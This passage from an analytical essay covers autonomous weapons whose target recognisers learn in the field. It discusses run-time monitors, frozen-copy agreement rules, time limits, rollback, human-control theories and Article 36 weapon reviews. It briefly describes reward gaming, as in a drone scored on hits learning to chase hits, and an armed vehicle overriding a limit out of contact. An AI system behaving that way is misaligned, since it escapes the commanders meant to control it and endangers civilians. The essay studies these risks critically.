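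To find the ranges, the software calculates the lowest and highest output that each part of the network could produce. For example, if the input is 2 and the weight is between 0.75 and 0.83, their product is between 1.50 and 1.66. The software then uses that interval as input to the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the final output. The result holds whatever data the network later learns from, including examples that an enemy has planted.

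But the guarantee covers accuracy only on the kind of data used to calculate the ranges. A recogniser that learns in a desert would stay about as accurate on the testers' pictures but might still misidentify everything in the desert. The intervals also widen from layer to layer, so in a deep network the early layers may have almost no room to change. The team tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs and short texts, and for the photographs it let only the last layer learn.

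Rare mistakes are also hard to rule out. The accuracy is measured on a finite set of test images, so the calculation includes a safety margin of √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N), where N is the number of images and β here is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 images and a 5 per cent chance, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, twelve times the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate that the drone in the earlier example had at launch. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images, although other statistical formulas for rare errors need far fewer. A guarantee of 98 per cent accuracy is not much use on a road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, because it could still allow the weapon to misidentify 40 of them.

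### Time limits, self-deactivation and rollback

A time limit restricts both how long the recogniser can drift and how many vehicles it scans. If the 2,000 civilian vehicles pass at a steady rate over ten hours, a drone limited to two hours scans 400 of them. Even at the drifted false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would flag about 4 civilian vehicles instead of 20. The timer should be a separate circuit that the learning software can't reset.

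A drone that cuts its motors in flight falls on whatever is below, so a sensible shutdown disarms the warhead first and then lands the drone, either immediately or at a place chosen beforehand. Testers can trigger the shutdown mechanism hundreds of times and count the failures, but they can't do the same for most of the versions a recogniser might turn into as it learns.

Designers also have to decide what happens after a monitor intervenes. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control as soon as the danger has passed from "latched" ones, which keep control until some further condition is met. The F-16 system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft's path is clear. For a weapon that has just tried to attack outside its area, a latch that keeps it disarmed until a person has examined it would be safer, though sensor faults would then end some missions.

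After the mission, the army can delete what the weapon learned and reload the approved version. Eight drones that diverged during the day would then start the next morning alike, and their operators' experience of them would still apply. Engineers can still use the recordings for offline learning and test the result. Rollback after a mission has no effect during it, however, and is irrelevant to a loitering munition, which flies only once. For a boat that stays out for a month, designers could schedule a reload every few hours. The partial reset that Lim and colleagues tested is a more selective form of rollback.

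### Making two recognisers agree

A frozen second recogniser can limit false alarms while the first keeps learning. In the earlier example, a drone patrols a road used by 2,000 civilian and 20 military vehicles. After drifting, its recogniser flags 20 civilian vehicles and 19 military ones. Suppose the drone also has a frozen copy of the software as it was at launch, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and may attack only what both recognisers flag.

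Any vehicle that both flag is one that the frozen copy flags. So the pair cannot raise more false alarms than the frozen copy does alone:

P(both flag a civilian vehicle) ≤ P(frozen copy flags it) = 0.1%

On this road, that means an average of at most 2 false targets per mission, however far the learner's own rate has drifted. The limit would hold even if the learner flagged every vehicle.

The two networks will often mistake the same lorry for a target, because they receive the same picture and the learner began as a copy of the other. Multiplying their error rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent gives 0.001 per cent, or one false target in 50 missions, but the combined rate would be that low only if their mistakes were independent.

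The frozen copy misses 2 of the 20 military vehicles and the learner misses 1, so together they miss at most 3 and the drone still finds at least 17. The drawback is that the drone won't attack vehicles that the frozen copy cannot recognise at all, such as those under a new type of camouflage net, however well the learner recognises them. Learning can only make this weapon hold fire more often. That is useful if it learns to tell ambulances from troop carriers, but it doesn't help an army that wanted the drone to learn to find hidden armour.

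The rule also limits only the number of false targets, not their share of the vehicles the weapon may attack. If the learner drifts the other way and recognises only 8 of the military vehicles, but still makes both of the frozen copy's mistakes, then 2 of the 10 vehicles it may attack are civilian. If it attacked five of those 10 at random, it would hit an average of one civilian vehicle per mission, up from one every two missions at launch.

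### When the 0.1 per cent stops being true

The inequality itself cannot fail, but the number in it can. Testers measured the frozen copy's false-alarm rate in certain conditions, and the learning part of the weapon may take it into different ones. Say the tests used pictures taken in daylight from 200 metres up. Over several hours, the flight controller learns that the drone saves power at 600 metres. Vehicles look smaller from there, and the frozen copy's false-alarm rate is now 1 per cent. The worst cases then look like this, if it still finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles:

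| | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military vehicles flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone, after drift | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| Both must agree, test conditions | 2 | 17 | 11% |
| Both must agree, frozen copy's rate now 1% | 20 | 17 | 54% |

In the last row, the second recogniser has no advantage, although its weights have not changed since testing. A change of this size is plausible, since bad weather made Ngu and colleagues' frozen detector much less reliable.

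A tested error rate can also understate the risk if the drone photographs each vehicle several times and attacks if any one picture passes. An error rate of 0.1 per cent per picture could reach 1 per cent per vehicle after ten pictures. Testers have to measure the error rate of the whole decision, using as many pictures as the drone will use.

Even in the right conditions, the rate is an estimate. If the frozen copy made 10 mistakes on 10,000 civilian vehicles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent, so the expected number of false targets could be nearly 4. Even if the average is 2, about a third of missions would produce 3 or more, assuming mistakes fall at random.

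Run-time assurance can help here. Designers can turn the test conditions into limits that a monitor can enforce, so that the drone may attack only between 150 and 250 metres up, in daylight, with the camera at an angle that the testers tried. Designers should also avoid rewarding the learner whenever the frozen copy agrees with it, because that could make the frozen copy's mistakes more common, as happened with the scoring network in the drawer-opening experiment.

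Some conditions can't be measured with an instrument, such as whether the vehicles on the road are of a model that was absent from the tests, or whether farmers have started covering their tractors with nets. Software can score how unusual an image looks, but that score comes from another model with its own error rate.

### What an instrument can measure and what it can't

Hobbs and colleagues write every limit as a quantity that is calculated from the machine's state and must never fall below zero. For a boundary, it is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop; for a time limit, the seconds remaining; and for ammunition, the number of rounds left of those the commander allowed. A receiver, a clock and a counter supply these numbers, in units that don't change as the weapon learns. Engineers can establish each instrument's typical error by checking the receiver against a surveyed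 point, the clock against a better one and the counter against a count by hand.

Nothing comparable exists for whether a person is surrendering. Raised hands, a dropped rifle, a white cloth or a slow walk towards the enemy's lines may each mean surrender, depending on what the person intends and how others would understand it. Whether a building is occupied is in principle a physical fact, but a drone overhead can't observe it. A thermal camera may detect a warm room but miss a family in the cellar.

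An engineer could still write the rule in the required form. For example, the weapon could be allowed to fire only if the recogniser's estimated probability of surrender is below 5 per cent. The monitor would enforce that limit reliably, but it would depend on the recogniser's estimate. If the recogniser gave 2 per cent for a man who was surrendering, the monitor would allow the attack.

Although a satellite receiver also gives an estimate, engineers can give an error figure for it that stays valid from place to place, and they can detect many of its failures by comparing it with other sensors. An error rate for recognizing surrender that was measured on volunteers in a field in summer may be worthless for wounded men in snow. Wartime jamming reduces this difference but does not remove it.

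In these cases the weapon has a safe backup, because it can nearly always hold fire, but it lacks a monitor that can reliably detect when it should. Designers can set a frozen recogniser to stop the attack at any hint of a civilian. This would save lives, but the recogniser would still make some errors, so it could not guarantee a fixed limit.

When armies can't measure how reliably a weapon keeps to one limit, such as attacking only warships, they can also use measurable limits on area, time and number of attacks. A commander who knows that a stretch of sea contains only warships can confine the weapon to it and allow two attacks in the next half hour. The weapon's ability to tell vessels apart then matters less, and even if its recognition has drifted badly, it can make no more than two wrong attacks. A fishing boat can still enter the area, so the boundary's value depends on how complete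 and recent the commander's knowledge of those waters is.

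## Can a commander control a weapon that he cannot reach?

A commander can control a weapon he cannot reach by setting suitable limits beforehand, as long as the weapon keeps behaving as it did when he set them. If its target recogniser learns during the mission, he can no longer count on the weapon behaving the same way. Some writers think limits are not enough even for a weapon that does not learn during the mission, and want a person to approve or supervise every attack.

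### A person for every attack

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, list five ways of dividing the work between people and software, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
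4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set at the planning stage or at launch.

A weapon that loses contact can still fly on to a target somebody chose earlier, but it can select new targets only at level 5. Anyone who rules out level 5 therefore wants the weapon to stop selecting targets when the link fails.

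Human Rights Watch took roughly that position in a 2016 report. Nathan Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) quotes the organisation's demand that people control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". One argument for such control is that people and software make different mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini's later article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, mentions tests in which image recognisers mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person glancing at the pictures would have caught both errors. Onboard learning strengthens this argument, because the person approving the attack can recognise a school bus without knowing how the software has changed since the morning.

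Nathan Wood objects mainly that the rule would also forbid weapons that few people want to forbid, such as the systems on ships and armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming missiles, often too fast for anyone to approve each shot. He also says it is hard to tell what counts as one "individual attack". If a bomb scatters several warheads that each find a target, a strict reading might require a separate human decision for every warhead, although in the law of war "attack" can mean a larger combined effort. These are good objections to a rule for all weapons, but they are weaker against a rule for weapons that hunt vehicles along a public road.

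### Supervision in name only

A person beside the machine doesn't necessarily control it. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that people can keep morally meaningful control of weapons that use AI, even when a person formally makes the final decision. People tend to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. They often can't tell what the software based its answer on. They may also have almost no time to intervene, as with Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles and completes an engagement within a few seconds.

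*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) describes a test of automation bias in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than students working without one. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The subjects were students in a simulator, not soldiers in a command post, but soldiers may have less time to check a computer's advice.

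Schwarz cites a 2016 crash in which a Tesla driver relied on the car's automated driving and became distracted. The software failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry's trailer from the bright sky. The driver could have overridden the car at any time, but he didn't brake, and the crash killed him.

Learning would make supervision harder, regardless of speed. Schwarz cites research suggesting that operators can intervene sensibly only when what they see on the screen matches something they remember. They build these memories slowly, and she argues that frequent software updates already prevent them from forming a reliable picture of how a system behaves. A recogniser that updates itself every few minutes, without the notice that comes with a software release, would give them even less chance to form one.

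### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Human control can also fail with a weapon that does not learn. The American Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots them down. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew could have held fire, but they believed that a missile was coming for them and launched.

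A British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and included little on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had an incomplete picture of the airspace. The board also thought that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

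The Tornado case is a problem for both sides of the argument about control. A person was in a position to stop the attack and didn't, as Schwarz would expect. The limits people had set in advance also failed, because the classification criteria were too broad. But because the software was fixed, investigators could examine the same criteria that the battery had used and recommend changes for every other battery.

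### What training and screens can do

The board's findings also support a more hopeful reply to Schwarz, since the Tornado might have survived if crews had practised on false alarms as well as real threats. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, argue that training can help people reason about uncertain advice and judge how far to trust it. They also want less cluttered displays that are organised around the operator's goals and show when the software's abilities or behaviour have changed. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require weapon designs that let operators learn why the software proposes a target.

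Madison and colleagues admit that good design won't solve everything. Their proposed interface, OpsVision, which would arrange information around the user in virtual space, is only a concept. They also concede that when software changes its behaviour by learning, a team finds it harder to keep a shared, accurate picture of what each member, human or machine, will do.

The operator needs to know which lorries the recogniser will mistake for launchers after its weights change. A display can show that the weights have changed, but not which mistakes will follow, and when the link fails it shows the operator nothing. The reply therefore works best for piloted and supervised weapons, and hardly at all for weapons that nobody can reach.

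### More control for some weapons than for others

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to fill three roles in every case. Somebody must be able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians. Somebody must know and decide enough for a court to hold them responsible for a crime. And a human being, not a device, must decide whether to take a life. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single rule for all weapons, and say that how much involvement these roles require depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works.

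The default would be level 1 or 2, in which a person chooses the target, but states could agree on exceptions. A system that only shoots down incoming shells or missiles could run at level 4, with a supervisor. Level 3, in which a person approves the attack, would be enough when planners had already chosen the target, because that person would only have to confirm that nothing important had changed. It would also be enough in a desert or on the high seas where there are no civilians, since the person could still check whether the people under attack were wounded or surrendering.

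Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the area and time are so narrow that the commander in effect chooses the targets. An officer who fires a salvo at a line of tanks has chosen them all in this sense, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Britain's Brimstone missile in its search mode is a harder case. The operator marks out a box on the map, and the missile looks for a target inside it. The missile can't circle and wait, so the operator must already believe that there are targets in the box, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still hold that the missile selects which one to hit. They note that an early version had only this mode, and that the Royal Air Force found it incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. The Royal Air Force was judging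 the mode for one campaign, so its decision doesn't show that nobody could control the missile in any setting.

They argue that "learned decision-making", loitering and swarming all call for more human control because they make a weapon harder to predict. The phrase "learned decision-making" includes frozen networks that learned offline. Onboard learning is a stronger reason for control, and it weakens one of their exceptions. A person who approves an attack on a planned target can check the latest pictures to see whether civilians have arrived, but those pictures won't show whether the weapon's recogniser has changed.

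Their default rule has an obvious practical weakness. They acknowledge that major military powers have resisted binding rules on human control, and a weapon would stay at level 1 or 2 until states agreed on an exception. But as an account of what control requires, the rule clearly implies that a learning weapon without a link shouldn't select targets.

### Control at the planning stage

The Dutch government has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack. On this view, a weapon can be under control even if the commander cannot reach it during the attack.

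Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this up to a point for known targets at known locations, but reject it for weapons that search for targets as they go. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting Harpy, can circle for up to nine hours. In that time an enemy could move a mobile radar from empty ground to a spot beside a school. The state would still owe the children there its care, but nobody acting for the state could protect them.

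They put the point more exactly with a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander has control over an outcome if there is an order they can give for which two things are true:

- If they give it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations.
- If they don't give it, the outcome doesn't occur in any relevantly similar situation.

The outcome can be a probability, such as a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher. Commanders can know that they have this kind of control only if they are confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they planned for. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this confidence falls as the battlefield becomes more crowded and changeable.

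Onboard learning adds a difficulty because it can change the weapon itself. Two situations are relevantly similar only if the same kind of weapon is acting in them. A weapon whose recogniser has changed since launch may no longer be the same kind of weapon, even if the battlefield is exactly as the commander expected.

### Extending a person's will

Nathan Wood gives the fullest defence of control without contact. He argues that people control a weapon if they set the rules it follows and understand it well enough to foresee the likely results, even if nobody is present when it applies those rules.

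His main example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can reliably tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are asleep and enemy tanks may still be moving. The commander can also require several sensors to agree, add a camera where vehicles are more varied, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks hardly register. The hardware also limits the damage a weapon can do, since a drone carrying one grenade can't bring down a block of flats.

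Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending". If an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and launches a weapon that can do it, each armoured vehicle it hits is one the officer meant to destroy. If it hits a bulldozer instead, and the officer knew of that risk, Wood says the officer controlled the weapon but not every outcome. He compares the officer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

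A "will-offloading" system has the opposite effect. Wood's example is software that recommends targets to an analyst. The analyst makes the final decision, but the software's recommendation comes first and seems to draw on far more information than any person could consider. If the analyst gets used to agreeing, the decision is human only in form. Wood doesn't say all such software has this effect, and thinks design and training matter a great deal. Still, on his account, an officer who carefully plans the use of a weapon that nobody can recall may have more control than one who approves 80 computer-generated targets in a morning.

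One could object that somebody also set the parameters of the recommending software, so the two cases are alike. Wood replies that the person launching the weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, including who else might be there, whereas the analyst starts from the machine's answer. That is true of careful commanders, but a hurried one could accept the default settings and launch, offloading the decision as much as the analyst does. The distinction therefore depends more on how people use a system than on what kind of system it is.

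Wood's definition of control is also fairly easy to meet. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun but is using it with criminal negligence. If so, the fact that an autonomous weapon is under meaningful human control is not very reassuring. Most of the protection in his theory comes from the further requirement that the commander be competent, which means knowing what the weapon does well and badly and choosing limits to match.

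### Scatter and drift

Onboard learning undermines that knowledge. Wood says in a footnote that his argument assumes people have ultimate control over a weapon's programs, which rules out weapons that can learn during use. In his conclusion, he lists these weapons among the systems that armies probably shouldn't deploy at all.

Nobody can predict where a particular grenade fragment will fly, but testers can set off hundreds of grenades and measure how many fragments a grenade usually produces and how far they travel. The next grenade will scatter its fragments in much the same pattern, so a soldier who knows the pattern can decide whether to throw. If a weapon's target-recognition software learns in the field, its pattern of effects can change, as if a grenade's lethal radius grew or shrank on the way to the target.

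The same thing can happen to a time limit. Suppose 200 civilian vehicles an hour pass along the road in the earlier example, and the commander is willing to accept an average of one false target per mission. A frozen recogniser that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them produces 0.2 false targets an hour, so the commander sets the timer to five hours. Now suppose the recogniser learns, and its false-alarm rate climbs steadily to 1 per cent over ten hours. The average number of false targets after t hours is then:

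0.2t + 0.09t²

After five hours that comes to 3.25. To keep it at one, the commander would have had to set the timer to about 2.4 hours. The timer worked, and the weapon followed every order. But five hours was the right limit only for the recogniser the commander knew about, and to arrive at 2.4 hours the commander would have needed to know in advance how fast the recogniser would drift.

One of Wood's own examples seems to conflict with his exclusion of learning. An office thermostat uses machine learning to get better at judging how warm its owner feels. It lowers the heating because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. Wood says that the thermostat is still under the owner's control, even if the owner can adjust it only once a day, and that the owner simply forgot about the colleague.

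If the thermostat learns while in use in the office, then learning in use doesn't by itself rule out control. The owner is in the room every day, notices when it gets too cold and knows roughly how far the temperature can move. Wood could also accept that a commander controls a drone that relearns how to fly in the wind while its recogniser stays frozen. His argument only needs to exclude learning that can change the facts on which the commander based the limits.

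### Responding to reasons

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a more demanding standard, which Wood describes in order to criticise it. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. Under "tracing", the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who has a proper moral understanding of it. The philosophers concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking test because they couldn't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to all the morally important features of their surroundings.

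Wood answers that the law has never required weapons to respond to reasons. A rifle doesn't, and nobody thinks it is beyond its owner's control. That is fair, but a rifle doesn't select targets. Once a weapon takes over part of the selection, it matters whether the weapon stops when an ambulance drives up, and a commander who can't reach it can't stop it himself.

On this theory, learning could improve a weapon in one respect and worsen it in the other. A recogniser that learned to tell ambulances from troop carriers would respond better to a fact that matters morally. But nobody would have examined the version making the distinction, so it would be harder to trace its attacks to a person who understood them. The improvement is also far from certain, because a machine learns whatever its score rewards, as the drawer-opening robot showed, and a drone scored on hits would learn to get more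 hits.

Wood and Schwarz build on the same account of responsibility, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Wood uses it to argue that a thermostat's adjustments belong to its owner, while Schwarz uses it to argue that operators of AI weapons often can't own the decisions they approve. They disagree mostly about how well people can understand the machine. Neither gives a reason to think that anyone could own a change they don't know about.

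### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong concept for autonomous machines. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, based on what armies call mission command. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the risks they will accept, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. This helps against an enemy that jams radios, because subordinates who know the purpose can carry on without further instructions.

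In an earlier assessment, published in 2020, Robert Bunker found that machines could only partly follow a commander's intent or act independently within it ("disciplined initiative"). Hepworth and colleagues say machines can do both, with initiative kept within bounds. They agree with Bunker that a machine can't take part in mutual trust, because it can't return the confidence a commander has in it.

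They explain the idea with an invented story about an unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

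The ambulance example is a poor guide to weapons, though Hepworth and colleagues may well be right that it shows disciplined initiative. A human driver who waited at the tree for permission while the patient bled would have misunderstood the order. But suppose an armed vehicle needs permission to cross a certain ridge and detects what its software takes for a rocket launcher on the other side. It cannot contact its commander, so it crosses anyway because the purpose of its mission is to destroy launchers. It would then have overridden the limit just when nobody could check the decision. The UN group's draft instead left significant changes to mission parameters to people.

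The story also skips the hard technical part. The vehicle has to turn a spoken order into priorities that software can apply, and people had trained, evaluated and certified it for such missions months before. Hepworth and colleagues want designers to shape such a machine's choices through constraints and preferences that match the commander's, and say they don't aim to predict everything it will do. If the machine went on learning after certification, those preferences could shift. The story ends with the vehicle reviewing its own performance to improve itself for later missions, with no mention of whether anybody certifies it again.

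### Soldiers learn too

A commander may send a patrol behind enemy lines for a week without radio contact. The soldiers keep learning while they are away. They may find out which farm tracks are mined and what the enemy's new camouflage looks like, and they will act on what they learn without asking. Few people would say that the commander had lost meaningful control of the patrol, so why should a weapon that learns be different?

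Soldiers understand the purpose of an order. If a patrol ordered to destroy vehicles under camouflage nets sees a farmer pull a net off a tractor, it learns that a net isn't enough to identify a target, because it knows the aim was to hurt the enemy's army. A recogniser that has learned to associate nets with armoured vehicles is guided only by its loss function. A commander can therefore give soldiers fairly loose limits and rely on their judgement in unclear cases, but a weapon's limits have to be tight enough to prevent harm even if it chooses targets badly.

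Soldiers can also explain themselves. Madison and colleagues describe two US Army routines for this. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates repeat the mission and its purpose in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out, including routes, timing and risks, and the commander corrects any misunderstandings. When the patrol returns, officers can ask what it learned and why it fired.

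Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle also gives a back briefing, but software could repeat an order perfectly and still confuse a bulldozer with a tank. A test of what it recognises is a better equivalent. Engineers can show a frozen recogniser 10,000 pictures overnight, which no officer could do with a soldier, so in this respect a frozen weapon is easier to test than a person. The advantage disappears once the weapon starts to learn out of contact, because its commander would have to test it again before trusting what they knew about it, and can't do so until it comes back.

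The threat of punishment gives soldiers a reason to obey the law when nobody is watching. It can't deter a weapon, so an army has to build restraints into the weapon beforehand. A court can also try a soldier who commits a crime against orders, but if a weapon causes the same harm against its instructions, any blame has to fall on the people who designed, approved or launched it.

Soldiers also make grave mistakes. In 2015 American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute this to poor intelligence, poor communication and a failure to identify the target properly. Everyone involved could understand the purpose of the mission and could be questioned and punished. A defender of learning weapons could fairly say that they should be compared with soldiers as they are. But soldiers and learning weapons differ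 in how a commander can discover and correct a mistake, and this would remain true even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a patrol.

### The comparison with dogs

A weapon that learns in the field may be more like a military dog than a soldier. A dog learns from experience, can't explain itself and doesn't know what the war is about. Nobody can put it on trial, and if it bites the wrong person, people blame its handler. Armies still use dogs, so a commander can take responsibility for a learning creature that doesn't understand its orders.

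This is acceptable mostly because of the handler, who works with the same dog for a long time and usually stays close enough to see what it is doing and call it back. If the dog picks up a bad habit, the handler can notice within days and retrain it. A dog also can't do much harm before somebody intervenes, since it can bite only one person at a time. And people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and have a fair idea of how they go wrong.

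A learning weapon without a communications link has no handler nearby. It might change within hours, in ways no trainer has seen, and one mistake could kill many people. The comparison supports learning in unarmed or lightly armed machines that work close to their operators, such as a scout robot that learns which ground it can cross, but not in machines sent out alone with explosives.

People who work with a machine can misread its behavior. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might believe it had grown fond of him and treat it like the platoon's dog. The real cause would be a reward function that gave too much weight to familiar data when the vehicle chose which radio beacon to follow. Soldiers who think they know a machine's character may expect it to be loyal or careful in situations where it has no such disposition.

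### Who answers for the attack

Hepworth and colleagues deny that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility. Behind every launch is a chain of people who designed the weapon, approved it, ordered its use and sent it out, and armies already have rules for holding them to account. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that each of them may have a good excuse. The commander couldn't foresee a bizarre recognition error, the programmer didn't choose the battlefield and the testers couldn't try every situation. A criminal court normally has to find that the accused intended the wrong or knew enough about it. If nobody did, it can't convict anyone, even though somebody caused the deaths.

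Both claims can be true. Someone always launches the weapon, but that person may not know enough to deserve punishment. To close this gap, the philosopher Susanne Burri suggests that commanders should use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible, and should be responsible if they use it anywhere else. This is a reasonable demand for a frozen weapon, because a commander can see from test results where it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who discuss her proposal, doubt that commanders can make this judgement in confused fighting.

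They also reject the idea that the state could simply pay for all the damage. They think compensation can't replace criminal punishment, because it repairs some of the harm but doesn't publicly condemn the act as punishment does.

Onboard learning gives everyone in the chain a better excuse. The testers approved a different version, the programmer wrote a learning rule that worked as intended, and the commander relied on the test results. But somebody can still fairly be held responsible for deciding to let the weapon's target recognition change while nobody could check it. A junior officer who launches the weapon on orders may have had no say in that decision and may not even know that learning is switched on. To keep responsibility clear, an army could make learning a separate setting, off by default, and require a named senior officer to record the reasons for turning it on.

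## What do law and policy require of a weapon that changes after approval?

Many states have a legal duty to check a new weapon before they adopt it, but no treaty has a specific rule for a weapon that keeps changing afterwards. Lawyers have proposed ways to extend that check to weapons that learn. Diplomats in Geneva have tried to write new rules, and in September 2026 they agreed on a text, not yet binding, that deals with changes to a weapon's mission parameters.

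### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this check a legal review. It is meant to let an army find out that a weapon is unlawful before anybody fires it.

The article leaves the method to each state, and few seem to do much about it. As of 2023, there was public evidence of reviews from only a handful of countries. Nor has the duty clearly become customary law, the part of international law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. But membership of the protocol is a poor guide to practice. The United States is not a party, yet its review process is older than the protocol and unusually rigorous. Ukraine's delegate made the general point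 on 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's talks. Some states outside the protocol have effective procedures, he said, and some inside it have none. (Speech-recognition software makes these transcripts, and they are not official records, so single words may be wrong.)

For most weapons, reviewers examine the weapon itself. They ask, for instance, whether it causes needless suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target, but not how soldiers will choose targets. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that choice, so the review has to cover targeting too. William Boothby, a British military lawyer, argued in 2018 that reviewers should ask whether the technology, in its intended use, allows an army to comply with the rules on targeting.

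Reviewers then need a pass mark, but the law doesn't set a numerical one. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker had a "reasonable belief" about the target. At least two states tell their forces to be reasonably certain. In a handbook for drafting rules of engagement, the test is whether somebody has identified the target by eye or with certain instruments. None of these standards converts easily into an error rate. It is hard to say, for example, whether a recogniser's estimate of a 93 per cent chance that an object is a rocket launcher amounts to a reasonable belief. Some commentators want machines to do at least as well as a trained operator, and others would set the mark according to how much harm a failure could do.

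A reviewer can set a threshold for a weapon that doesn't change after approval and compare the test results with it. But if the weapon keeps learning in the field, those results describe only how it was before deployment.

### Reviewing what a weapon could become

One answer is to review the learning rule along with the weapon. Before launch, reviewers would work out every change the rule could make in response to anything the weapon might meet, and check that all the resulting behaviour was lawful. This is possible for a tightly limited learner. A reviewer can be confident, for example, that a drone that re-estimates 12 wind coefficients can't acquire a new kind of target. But a recogniser may have millions of weights, and an enemy controls much of its input, so nobody could list all the versions it might turn into, let alone test them.

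Many writers therefore want armies to repeat the review throughout the weapon's service. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi described one such scheme in 2021. A state would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios and accept that the tests were incomplete. The developers would then monitor the weapon in use and report to regulators, who could re-evaluate it and order corrections.

There is a good legal basis for reviewing a weapon again when it changes after approval. States that conduct legal reviews generally treat an old weapon as new if a modification could matter legally, and the Red Cross takes the same view. They presumably had engineers' changes in mind, but the reasoning applies equally well to changes that the weapon makes by itself.

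Repeated reviews can come too late. If a drone learns on Monday to attack vehicles under nets, and reviewers examine it on Friday, the army has spent four days using a weapon that nobody approved, which Article 36 exists to prevent. To comply, each review would have to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review.

The recogniser from the earlier examples shows what this demands. Its false-alarm rate climbed steadily from 0.1 to 1 per cent over ten hours, or 0.09 percentage points an hour. Suppose the reviewers decide that using it on a certain road is lawful as long as the rate stays below 0.3 per cent. The next review is then due after:

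(0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 2.2 hours

To set this interval in advance, the reviewers would need to know the fastest rate at which the recogniser could get worse, not just the average rate. Lim and colleagues saw one network collapse abruptly, and if that can happen, no interval is short enough.

A schedule of reviews works only if designers restrict how much the weapon can learn between reviews. Run-time assurance can enforce some of these restrictions, such as a boundary on the map. Nobody can review a weapon without a communications link until it returns, so the interval between reviews is at least as long as the mission. A loitering munition never returns, so its only review takes place before launch and has to cover everything it might learn.

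### Doing the same job better

Requiring a new review after every change would be excessive. One proposed test separates optimisation, where the weapon finds a better way to pursue a fixed goal, from modification, which goes further. A gun that learns to aim ahead of moving vehicles has been optimised. Its shots land in different places, but it still has the purpose reviewers approved, which is to find and hit vehicles.

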